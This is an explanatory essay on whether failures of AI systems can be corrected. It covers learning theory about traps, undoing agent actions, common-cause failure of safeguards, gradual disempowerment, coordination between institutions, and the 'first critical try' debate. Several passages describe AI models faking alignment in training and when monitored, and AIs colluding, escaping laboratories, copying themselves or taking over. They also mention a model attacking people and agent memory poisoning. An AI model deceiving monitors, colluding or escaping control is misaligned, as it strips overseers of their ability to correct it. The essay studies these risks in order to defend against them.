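### What theory shows about learning near traps

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This rules out traps, which an agent could never escape. Christiano's low-stakes bound also excludes them, by limiting how much harm one decision can do. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without such assumptions.

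Their theorem concerns agents with a very strong guarantee that they will eventually act optimally in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer could calculate. More exactly, the gap between the value the agent obtains and the best value available from its current situation must shrink to zero with probability 1. Value is a weighted average of future rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

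The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the agent's true environment has a value approaching 1, so the agent can never secure nearly perfect rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven.

They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. An event is inaccessible if no recurring situation that the agent can recognise gives the agent at least some fixed chance of causing the event. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their terminology, incapacitated. A slightly weaker result holds for agents whose gap shrinks to zero only on average over time.

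The proof relies on the agent having to try everything. Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after a hundred attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives perfect rewards forever once the agent makes a 101st attempt. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must therefore try again, and the same reasoning applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving endless attempts is zero.

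This optimality guarantee compares the agent with the best policy from its current state, so it does not penalise falling into a trap. If every action in the trap is equally bad, then every action is optimal, and the agent still satisfies the definition.

The theorem does not show that every learning system will destroy itself. It gives no time limit, and engineers do not have to build agents with this guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, lacks the guarantee and may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. The word "incapacitated" is also debatable, because it covers a cleaning robot whose owner has fenced off the stairs, which seems harmless. Cohen and colleagues reply that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before it lost all means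 of destroying itself.

They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more often it asks the mentor to act. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. The proof assumes that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that the agent gives little weight to the very distant future. The agent is safe only if the mentor explores safely.

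*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how much help such an agent needs. In the model, an agent makes T decisions, each with some probability of avoiding an irreparable error. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, but it never observes the probabilities.

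Their first result is negative. If the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than T, so that it gradually becomes self-sufficient, then in the worst case the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches 1 while the agent's approaches 0. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in the next, so the agent has to guess wherever it has not asked. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

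The positive result needs further assumptions.

- The mentor follows a rule from a set that the agent knows, and this set is simple enough to learn by standard mathematical measures.
- If the agent applies the mentor's advice from one situation to another, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation.
- The agent can measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.
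- The mentor answers whenever the agent asks.

Under these assumptions, there is an algorithm for which the gap between the agent's and the mentor's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, and so does the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help. It normally follows what it has learned, but asks whenever the nearest relevant advice comes from a situation more than a distance r away. If it departs from the mentor's choice m times, the total added risk is at most

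m × L × r

With 50 departures, each adding at most one in 10,000, the total is at most 0.5 per cent. The agent still makes mistakes, but only in familiar situations, where a mistake does little harm.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment with traps, an unlimited number of states and no resets. They give the example of two unmarked doors, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without outside information, no agent can guarantee a good result. They prove that, with a mentor and similar assumptions, the average reward lost per decision and the share of decisions that need help both go to zero. They measure lost reward against what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it includes everything the agent loses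 after entering a trap.

The guarantee takes effect slowly when situations are complicated. If each situation is described by n numbers, the bound on the share of decisions that need help shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 2), where T is the number of decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million decisions is about 3 per cent when n is 1, but 53 per cent when n is 10. Reaching 1 per cent when n is 10 would take about 10⁴⁴ decisions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and that measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

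An agent without a mentor needs some other protection. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) let the agent choose between following an existing policy, which may cause unlimited harm, and abstaining, which always has zero loss. They assume that the policy is beneficial in the most familiar situation and that its results change only gradually as situations become less familiar. An agent that always follows the policy on its first turn, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. A cautious algorithm makes the average loss per decision approach zero if the situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this.

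The assumption that an agent can abstain without causing harm is a strong one. A model can usually decline to answer a question safely, but an autopilot cannot safely stop flying a plane in mid-air. In each of these positive results, the agent learns about permanent harm from a source such as a mentor's advice or results from similar situations, rather than by suffering it. A developer who relies on trial and error alone has no comparable guarantee.

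### Undoing the actions of AI agents

Reversibility has become a practical problem with AI agents, which are models that use tools to edit files, send messages or make payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which is the text it is working from, and the effects of its actions on the outside world. A developer can always roll back the context by deleting the latest part, but whether the outside effects can be rolled back depends on the action.

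A developer can also restore an agent's earlier state without reversing its effects outside the system. If the agent is restored to a point before it made a payment, it has no record of paying and may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes a system called ACRFence that keeps a separate record of irreversible effects to control such repeats.

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes according to what recovery is possible.

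- R0: the action has no outside effect, as when the agent reads a file.
- R1: the agent can restore the previous state exactly.
- R2: a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent at a limited and predictable cost.
- R3: recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- R4: nothing can recall the effect or make up for it.

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a complete record of that state, it has the authority to write that state back without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup can supply the record, but anyone who has already read a message may still remember it after the restore.

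They applied the scheme to 536 agent tools. In their draft labels, 62 per cent of the tools were R0 and 21 per cent were R4. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools again with AI assistance. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change or carry out the recovery. Since Sufi helped devise the classes and still agreed with only about half of the draft labels, a developer should not rely on a label without testing that the recovery it describes works.

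Waghmare and Sufi's tests show how undoing an agent's change can also destroy later work. They let an agent edit a file, then edited a different paragraph, as a colleague might, and restored the agent's saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this removed both edits. A method that merged the changes kept the later edit, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the decision to a person. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted a row someone had added since. The longer people take to notice a mistake, the more later work they may destroy by undoing it.

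Few systems can undo much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability it found, and rollback of outside effects as rarer still. Suppose an attacker plants a false supplier address in an agent's memory. The developer can easily delete the address, but to repair the damage, they must also know which orders the agent placed because of it, and few systems record this when the agent acts. Even with such a record, the developer would have to persuade the recipients to return the goods.

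Developers can sometimes delay an action so that people have time to cancel it. Gmail's "Undo Send" button works by holding a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. The delay is useful, but it only postpones the point at which the action becomes irreversible, and the button disappears once the message is sent.

The alternative is to ask a person before any action that may be hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to records of 1,209 harmless agent runs, and it would have asked for approval 1,904 times. Only 119 of the 770 originally successful runs would have finished without an interruption. The rule also covered the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular step, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that asked only before changes. Approvals protect people only if they keep reading the requests, and with so many requests, many people will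 probably stop.

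## When a failure disables the means of correcting it

People who have stopped reading approval requests can start again. Some failures are harder to recover from because they damage the tools, staff or authority needed to correct them. Such a failure can be permanent even if it is slow, visible and reversible in principle, and so meets the first three conditions for recoverability.

### Viking 1

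NASA's Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976 for a 90-day mission, and six years later it was still sending pictures and weather data. By January 1982, three of its four batteries were losing capacity. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) describes how engineers tried to prolong the batteries' life. On 19 November 1982, they commanded the lander to discharge its batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time, and its next transmission never arrived.

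The engineers first suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. Within a week they realised they had written the new battery instructions over the numbers that kept the lander's main antenna pointed at Earth. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other worked only through that antenna, so the lander needed correct pointing both to receive commands and to transmit.

In January 1982, NASA engineers had loaded a fallback program in case the lander's second receiver failed. If the lander received nothing for about two months, the program would make it transmit on its own. But the program relied on the same antenna and pointing data, so the faulty update probably disabled it too.

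The mistake itself was easy to reverse. The engineers knew what they had overwritten, and according to the recovery log, any one of the command sequences they sent on 1 February 1983 would have been enough to reprogram the lander. They also calculated that the lander could still receive a strong signal from well outside its antenna's main beam. The essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, which uses Viking 1 as its first example, therefore goes too far in claiming that the lander could receive no further updates. It also wrongly states that the antenna had been pointing at the Viking orbiter, which controllers had switched off in 1980.

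The lander never answered, and nobody established exactly why. Its computer may have shut down, or the antenna may have stuck. JPL, which managed the mission, announced in April that contact was probably impossible, although engineers would listen for an automatic transmission on 5 May (*Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded*, 1983). NASA confirms that the later attempts failed. It dates the faulty command to 11 November, but Mudgway's detailed log from the time is probably the better source for that date.

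The means of correction had deteriorated on Earth as well. After the main mission, NASA retired the computers that sent Viking's commands automatically. Staff then had to load each command by hand, which took two minutes. The February recovery plan called for 30 commands every 20 minutes. Loading that many by hand would have taken an hour, so engineers had to write new software before they could try the plan. In early December, staff had left a required opening sequence out of three transmissions, which made them useless.

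In the CrowdStrike outage, technicians could at least walk up to the crashed computers and repair them by hand. A safety argument that relies on a remote update should therefore identify another way to reach the system that still works if the update breaks the remote link.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables both a system and the safeguard meant to protect against its failure. A single cause can also disable two safeguards at once, which makes a pair of safeguards much less reliable than it appears.

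Suppose each of two safeguards fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose that some of the failures come from a shared cause, such as a power cut, that always disables both. Let c be the probability of the shared cause on a given use, and r the probability that a safeguard fails for its own reasons when the shared cause is absent. Each safeguard still fails once in 100 uses, so

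c + (1 − c)r = 0.01

Both safeguards fail if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not and each fails separately. The probability of this is

c + (1 − c)r²

| Share of each safeguard's failures that come from the shared cause | Joint failures per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 per cent | about 2 |
| 10 per cent | about 11 |
| 50 per cent | about 50 |
| All | 100 |

If a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of two safeguards' failures, they are about eleven times as likely to fail together. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness reduces the rate of joint failure only from about 11 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. Adding more such safeguards cannot reduce it further, because the shared cause disables them all.

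Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the problem, because each would fail at the expected rate of one in 100. Joint tests would reveal it only after many trials. At a rate of 11 joint failures per 10,000 uses, 100 joint tests have a 90 per cent chance of showing none.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies this reasoning to methods for making AI systems behave as people want. It notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both appeal to defence in depth, the practice of using several safeguards in case some fail. If ten techniques each failed a tenth of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail in one case in ten billion. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together a tenth of the time, and the extra nine would add no protection.

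Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into how developers already train models.

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kinds they prefer.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model does the rating, using written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor provides the training examples for a more capable model.

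Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could make all three techniques fail. AI capabilities might advance very far or in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in its development to pretend to be aligned. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might cause misbehaviour in many other areas. Checking an answer might be little easier than producing it. A model might behave well in training but apply the wrong lesson in new situations. The two techniques that use AI supervision could also fail if the models colluded.

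Other techniques overlap less. In debate, two models argue before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty, and Dung and Mai think it could work even if models colluded. Together they would cover almost every condition on the list, but both could still fail if the model learned the wrong lesson from training. Nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

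The analysis is a useful warning, but it rests on judgement rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. Their table is inconsistent with their text on whether one technique, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. A list of shared conditions also does not show how often they occur, so it cannot give a value for c.

Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison, but a monitor-and-respond argument depends on whether training and monitoring can fail for the same reason. A model that has learned to pretend during training may also pretend when it is monitored. If the monitor is another model that the same company trained in the same way, it may share the fault it is supposed to detect.

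### Systems that become too costly to switch off

Correction can also fail because nobody is willing to accept the harm it would cause. Suppose a group of hospitals lets an AI system schedule its surgeries. In the first month, the staff can return to their old method overnight. Five years later, the human schedulers have left and nobody has trained replacements. The staff can still switch the system off, but they would have to cancel surgeries for weeks.

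Dependence on a system makes it more expensive to shut down. This is one way Collingridge's dilemma of control arises, and it raises the amount of evidence managers need before they act. Suppose a fault, if real, will do £100 million of harm unless managers shut the system down. If a shutdown costs £1 million, it is worthwhile once they think there is a 1 per cent chance that the fault is real. If it costs £60 million, they need to be 60 per cent sure. If it costs more than £100 million, they will leave the system running even when they are certain. Dependence therefore lengthens the response latency, because managers wait for stronger evidence while the harm continues.

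Leaving the system on may be the right decision by then, since cancelled operations also hurt people. The hospitals' mistake was giving up their alternative earlier without counting it as a safety measure. The fallbacks O'Brien and colleagues recommend would need trained staff who practise using them, and a company that pays for such staff has higher costs than a competitor that does not.

The human alternative to an AI system may even disappear before the system arrives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that companies and workers have less reason to invest in learning a task they expect a machine to take over. A student who expects software to read X-rays may decide not to become a radiologist, leaving hospitals with fewer people who could take over if the software failed.

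### Deterioration in small steps

Christiano's low-stakes setting excludes sudden disasters, but he does not consider it safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people did not understand what an AI was doing there, it could still cause enormous trouble through a thousand small steps that nobody recognised as harmful. Retraining would reinforce any step that people approved by mistake.

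Suppose each step removes 0.1 per cent of people's remaining influence over some important institution. After 1,000 steps they have about 37 per cent of their original influence. An alarm that sounds when a single step removes more than 1 per cent will never go off. An alarm with the same threshold that compares the present with the starting point will go off at the eleventh step, but it needs a measurement from the beginning, like the baseline that the New Zealand court wanted for the salmon farms. There is no agreed way to measure people's influence over an economy or a government.

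Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail how such a decline might happen without any AI system planning it. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. A less visible reason is that these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses need workers and customers, so they have to provide some of what people want.

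States also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live mainly on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, many other states could become like them. If machines also did the policing, a government would have less reason to fear protest.

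The comparison with oil states supports part of the argument, since it suggests that governments respond less to citizens whose taxes they do not need. But those governments still rely on human officials and security forces, and no historical case shows what happens when a state needs almost no people.

The economy, culture and the state could correct one another, as when a government regulates a harmful industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can also do damage, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power but become dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes. These checks have what safety engineers call a common cause of failure, because each relies on human work that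 AI could replace.

Such a decline would be hard to see in ordinary statistics, because economic output could grow and crime could fall while people lost their say over both. Even if people noticed, competition would make the decline hard to stop, since a company or country that kept humans in charge of every decision might lose to one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become effectively irreversible, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing it.

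Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. It includes feedback that worsens the decline but ignores feedback that would slow it, such as political movements, strikes and open conflict. People also react to what they expect. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, widespread fear of AI could change politics long before AI replaced most workers. Jedlička therefore expects the path to branch, reverse or change suddenly.

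This is a good criticism of any claim that the decline will be smooth or inevitable. It is less reassuring about whether people could recover, because the timing of resistance matters. A strike works while an employer needs the strikers, and a mass protest works while the police might refuse to break it up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken these kinds of pressure, so early resistance could succeed where the same resistance twenty years later would fail. Conflict itself can also do lasting damage.

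Other critics doubt that the people at the top would give up their power. Shareholders and politicians want to keep control, and if they had AI systems that were honest and followed instructions, they could ask those systems whether a proposed change would disempower them. These critics think the more likely danger is that a few people end up controlling everything. Defenders of the argument answer with an example of two rival groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while the other gives the same instruction but adds that its human leaders must stay in charge. The first group has fewer constraints, so it may win even though its leaders lose control.

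The example assumes that keeping people in charge is a serious handicap, which may be true in fast-moving markets but much less so where laws require human approval. The critics are right that Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that everyone would lose power. But if a small group kept control, most people would still have lost their means of correcting mistakes and would have to rely on that group to correct them.

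### Whether institutions can respond

A developer may keep a working off switch and a trained fallback team and still fail to act, because the people with authority hesitate or because no single organisation has enough authority. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect the ability to respond together when prevention fails.

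Mengesha credits the policies with naming the people who decide, setting thresholds for stronger safeguards, and committing the company to withholding a model that lacks those safeguards. But the thresholds are internal to each company and cover one type of hazard at a time. If a model copies itself to outside servers and then does nothing obviously harmful, the developer can't switch off servers it doesn't own, the cloud company may not know what the program is, and a regulator may not know whether the event falls within its powers. Mengesha warns that in such a crisis, these organisations could be discussing their plans with each other for the first time.

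Commercial pressure makes preparation less likely, because a company pays for caution while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose a pause costs a company £100 million and reduces the expected harm to society by £1 billion, including £50 million that the company would have borne. The benefit is ten times the cost, but the company loses £50 million by pausing. Companies also resist precise commitments because vague ones leave them room to negotiate with regulators and rivals. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allows itself to weaken its safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. That provision may be realistic, but it makes Anthropic's safeguards depend on what the least cautious developer does.

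Uncertainty also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to avoid the disaster. AI developers face similar uncertainty because they disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and do not know what their competitors would do about them.

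Existing emergency arrangements offer a partial answer, and Mengesha accepts that governments could adapt them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so countries do not have to agree on terms during an accident. The International Health Regulations require governments to report certain disease threats within a set time. In the United States, a designated agency for each critical industry brings its companies together to share information. These arrangements are attractive for unidentified hazards because none of them requires anyone to predict the next emergency exactly.

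The older arrangements would not transfer easily to AI. Nuclear accidents and epidemics are relatively easy to classify, while an AI failure might begin as a software fault and end as a laboratory accident. Those arrangements also improved over decades as people learned from emergencies, and with AI there may be less time to respond and each emergency may do more harm. Even under the health regulations, many countries have less capacity than they formally committed to. The reply is therefore stronger on communication than on correction, since a shared alarm does not give anyone the power to stop a model.

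Mengesha proposes a register in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a common set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations that each expected the other to act first. Companies might also post a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

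The register does not need a global agreement, because it could start with a few willing participants. Mengesha admits that organisations might file impressive plans they could not carry out, and that a full register might create false confidence. Regular exercises would expose some of these unworkable plans, especially if participants had to respond without their usual AI tools.

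## Whether advanced AI allows a second attempt

Some researchers argue that people will have no second chance if they fail to control a sufficiently powerful AI, because the AI will then stop them from correcting it. They use the term "first critical try" for the first attempt where failure would prevent any further attempt. If they are right, a monitor-and-respond argument cannot cover that failure, however well it works for earlier ones.

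### The argument in three premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers expect that superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity) would cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of reasons for this view, with the first critical try near the top. He returned to the subject in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. The argument has three premises.

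1. At some point, one or more AI systems will be able to disempower humanity if they try.
2. If they do so, people will lose every means of correcting the mistake.
3. Evidence from weaker systems may not show how these systems will behave.

Conclusion: people will have to get a dangerous system right without having tested it under the conditions that matter.

In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's case for premise 1, arguing that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that computers usually pass that level quickly once they can do a task at all. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a program can practise against itself millions of times, so this speed is weak evidence about politics or war. But premise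 1 does not require the change to be fast or one AI to act alone.

Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because a humanity that could still correct the mistake would not be fully disempowered. In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky expected that people with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which ideas worked, so he does not claim that the problem is insoluble. He also thought humanity could not simply wait, because about two years after one developer could build a system able to destroy the world, five others could too.

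Most of the disagreement concerns premise 3. Yudkowsky argues for it partly on the grounds that developers cannot train a model on failures that kill everyone, so all their training and testing takes place where failure is survivable. He also argues that some faults may appear only in very capable systems. In 2022 he guessed that about half of the problems with superintelligence would emerge only after models had begun to fake good behaviour. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory, but they would have to predict all of them, reproduce them accurately, and find solutions that still worked on stronger models.

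A capable system may also recognise when a betrayal would succeed. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. An intelligent thief would return the ten dollars. In a comment on the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a spacecraft whose software contains a variable that is always 1 during tests and 0 only when astronauts are aboard. If many other calculations depended on this variable and engineers could not read the code, they would learn little about the real flight from their tests. Current models do not have such a perfect signal, but in AISI's test Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was being evaluated.

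### The Maginot Line

The 2026 essay presents Viking 1 and Mars Observer as projects that allowed only one attempt, but its main comparison is with the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning, and Yudkowsky thinks they would easily have held in the First World War. France left the Ardennes forest less protected because its commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, long enough for French troops to move there. In May 1940 the Germans came through too fast for French troops to do this, and France fell.

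Yudkowsky imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that a war allows only one attempt. The official argues that French and German soldiers will clash many times, and that France will not fall when one of its soldiers is killed. Yudkowsky calls this a fallacy of composition, because the official assumes that the whole project can survive a failure if its parts can. A founder can redesign a shoe many times, but usually gets only one chance to make the shoe company succeed before the money runs out. Yudkowsky says his opponents make the same mistake when they answer that developers will test many AI models.

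The imaginary official also expects to learn as the invasion proceeds, since the battalions will cross the border one after another. They did cross one after another, but France could not rebuild its defences between one battalion and the next. The invasion was continuous but not gradual, because it developed quickly compared with France's response.

Commenters on the essay corrected its history. One, citing military historians, explained that France built the line to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could fight one decisive battle and avoid another long war of attrition. The line did divert the attack, but the army lost the battle. The forts are therefore a poor example of a safeguard that fails when it faces a real attack. The estimate for the Ardennes is a better example, especially since France had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might get through.

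France did regain its independence in 1944, with the help of allies that Germany had not defeated. If AI systems disempowered all of humanity, no undefeated ally would remain to help, so in this respect the AI case is worse than the comparison suggests.

Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one attempt, and it succeeded. A side in a war needs only to make fewer serious mistakes than its enemy. The chance of success therefore depends on how hard the task is and how well people have prepared, as well as on the number of attempts.

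### What people can learn beforehand

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that almost any action is a critical try with respect to some assumption. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water assumes that it contains no deadly poison, and would die before they could learn from a mistake. This isn't worrying, because the assumption is almost certainly true. A critical try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely, and Carlsmith accepts that it might be with AI.

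Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing. They practise in situations where failure does less harm but that are similar enough to the real one to teach them what they need. The claim that people cannot practise this way with AI is separate from the claim that failure is final, and it needs its own evidence.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects researchers to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error" before then, partly by building small models of alignment failures and studying them as engineers study other faults. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, agreed and suggested that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to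 find and correct the tendency.

Events in 2026 partly support Christiano and Marks, since Claude Mythos 5's attempts to attack real people led to new research and to tighter controls at AISI. But these lessons come from models that could not have disempowered humanity, so they do not show how a model would behave if it could.

Other critics object to the word "first". They argue that developers have already built fairly general AI systems that are far too weak to take over, and that many more will follow before any system is strong enough. On this view, a system that disempowered humanity would be the last in a long series of attempts. The critics also doubt that it would really be humanity's attempt, since earlier AI systems would have helped to build it.

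Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an attempt counts as a first to the extent that it differs from all the earlier ones together. Kokotajlo likewise treats this as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit is very much a first attempt if no earlier rocket has left the atmosphere. A space capsule identical to ten that have already flown safely is hardly a first attempt, even with new astronauts aboard. Calling the dangerous system a "first try" or a "last try" does not establish how similar it is to the systems before it, so someone has to show that separately.

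An AI that wants to take over may also have only one attempt. If people catch it, they will be warned and may find it easier to persuade others to act. Some commenters on the essay therefore put their hopes in catching an early attempt. Others answer that people might never notice a failed attempt, that a company might pass it off as an ordinary security problem, and that later AIs could learn from the failed AI's mistakes. Catching one AI helps most if people address the cause as well as blocking the method it used.

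### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith uses decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to, to identify when a critical try begins. People are safe from a takeover before any AI has this advantage, because the AIs cannot carry one out, but afterwards they are safe only if the AIs choose not to. People might not know when an AI has gained the advantage, and more critical tries could follow as developers build stronger systems.

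Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage, which leave people different amounts of time.

| Kind of advantage | What a takeover requires | Time to notice and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI acts, without help from other AIs | People cannot count on any once it acts |
| Coordinated | Several AIs agree to act together | People may have time while the AIs are reaching agreement, if they can see the messages |
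| Short-term correlated | Several AIs seek power within a short period, without any agreement | Perhaps days, with no messages to intercept |
| Long-term correlated | Several AIs seek power over a long period, without any agreement | Perhaps months between one case and the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single AI from ever gaining a unilateral advantage, which they could do by keeping power widely distributed and continually improving their defences. However, defending against a superintelligent hacker might require another superintelligent system to run the cybersecurity, and supervising an assistant too clever for people to understand might require a third. These systems might then be able to take over together, even though none could do so alone.

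Such a group may be unable to coordinate if its members can communicate only through channels that people monitor. People could also rely less on AI guards by using simpler tools whose properties they can check, or technologies that favour the defender. Carlsmith considers these measures promising for systems only somewhat more capable than humans, but he expects it to be difficult to stop highly superintelligent systems from coordinating in settings that people do not understand.

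Blocking communication between AIs does not prevent a correlated takeover. Suppose an AI escapes from a laboratory in one country and copies itself onto other computers, and a second AI does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If the second escape comes six months later, people may have regained full control by then, but if it comes a few days later, they have to deal with both at once.

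The average number of escaped AIs at large is the time it takes to contain one divided by the average interval between escapes. If containment takes 30 days and an AI escapes every 180 days, the average is about 0.17, so most of the time there are none. If an AI escapes every three days, the average is 10. This calculation optimistically assumes that containment takes no longer when several AIs are at large.

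The interval could also shrink suddenly. A war or natural disaster might make a grab for power more likely to succeed and tempt many AIs at once. One AI's visible attempt might encourage others to join it or to act before people tightened their controls. Carlsmith therefore considers a short-term correlated advantage even harder to avoid than a coordinated one. A long-term correlated advantage would be more dangerous if it existed, because AIs could take over without acting at nearly the same time. But it is easier to prevent, because people have longer to deal with each case.

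A monitor-and-respond argument is therefore most useful against AIs that act separately over months. Against an AI with a unilateral advantage, it works only if people detect the danger before the AI acts, for example by measuring its capabilities during development and stopping in time.

### Whether people will have learned enough

Commenters on the 2026 essay argued at length about whether Yudkowsky's critics had misrepresented him. Some said that Christiano and Marks had argued against the claim that people can learn nothing from weaker systems, a claim Yudkowsky had never made. One compared this to a painter asking whether this month's sales will cover the rent, and a friend replying that the painter underestimates how much selling paintings helps with rent. Others replied that the 2022 list was so negative about earlier evidence that Christiano had exaggerated only mildly.

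Both sides now agree that there will probably be at least one critical try and that people will learn something useful before it, but they disagree about whether people will learn enough.

In the exchange, Marks restated his view that each level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe from which people cannot recover. He thinks people can substantially reduce that probability by studying weaker systems, using them to do safety research, and strengthening society's defences. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the next ones. In his view, the process ends either in such a catastrophe or in AI systems that can safely manage everything that follows. Marks thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation can fail but seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting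 it to work, and that the new essay does not change this.

If there are several critical tries, people have to succeed at all of them. With the usual human tendency towards optimism, Kokotajlo would give people about a two-thirds chance of success if they faced only one. Two independent tries with those odds would both succeed 44 per cent of the time. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if companies continue with their current plans, mainly because they are racing each other and understand their systems poorly.

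Safety can improve with every generation and still not improve fast enough. Suppose the risks of catastrophe in successive generations are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving nine generations is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 9/10 = 1/10

and it approaches zero as the generations continue. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving never falls below one half, however many generations there are. People can also limit the total risk by stopping after a few generations, or by reaching one that makes its successors safe.

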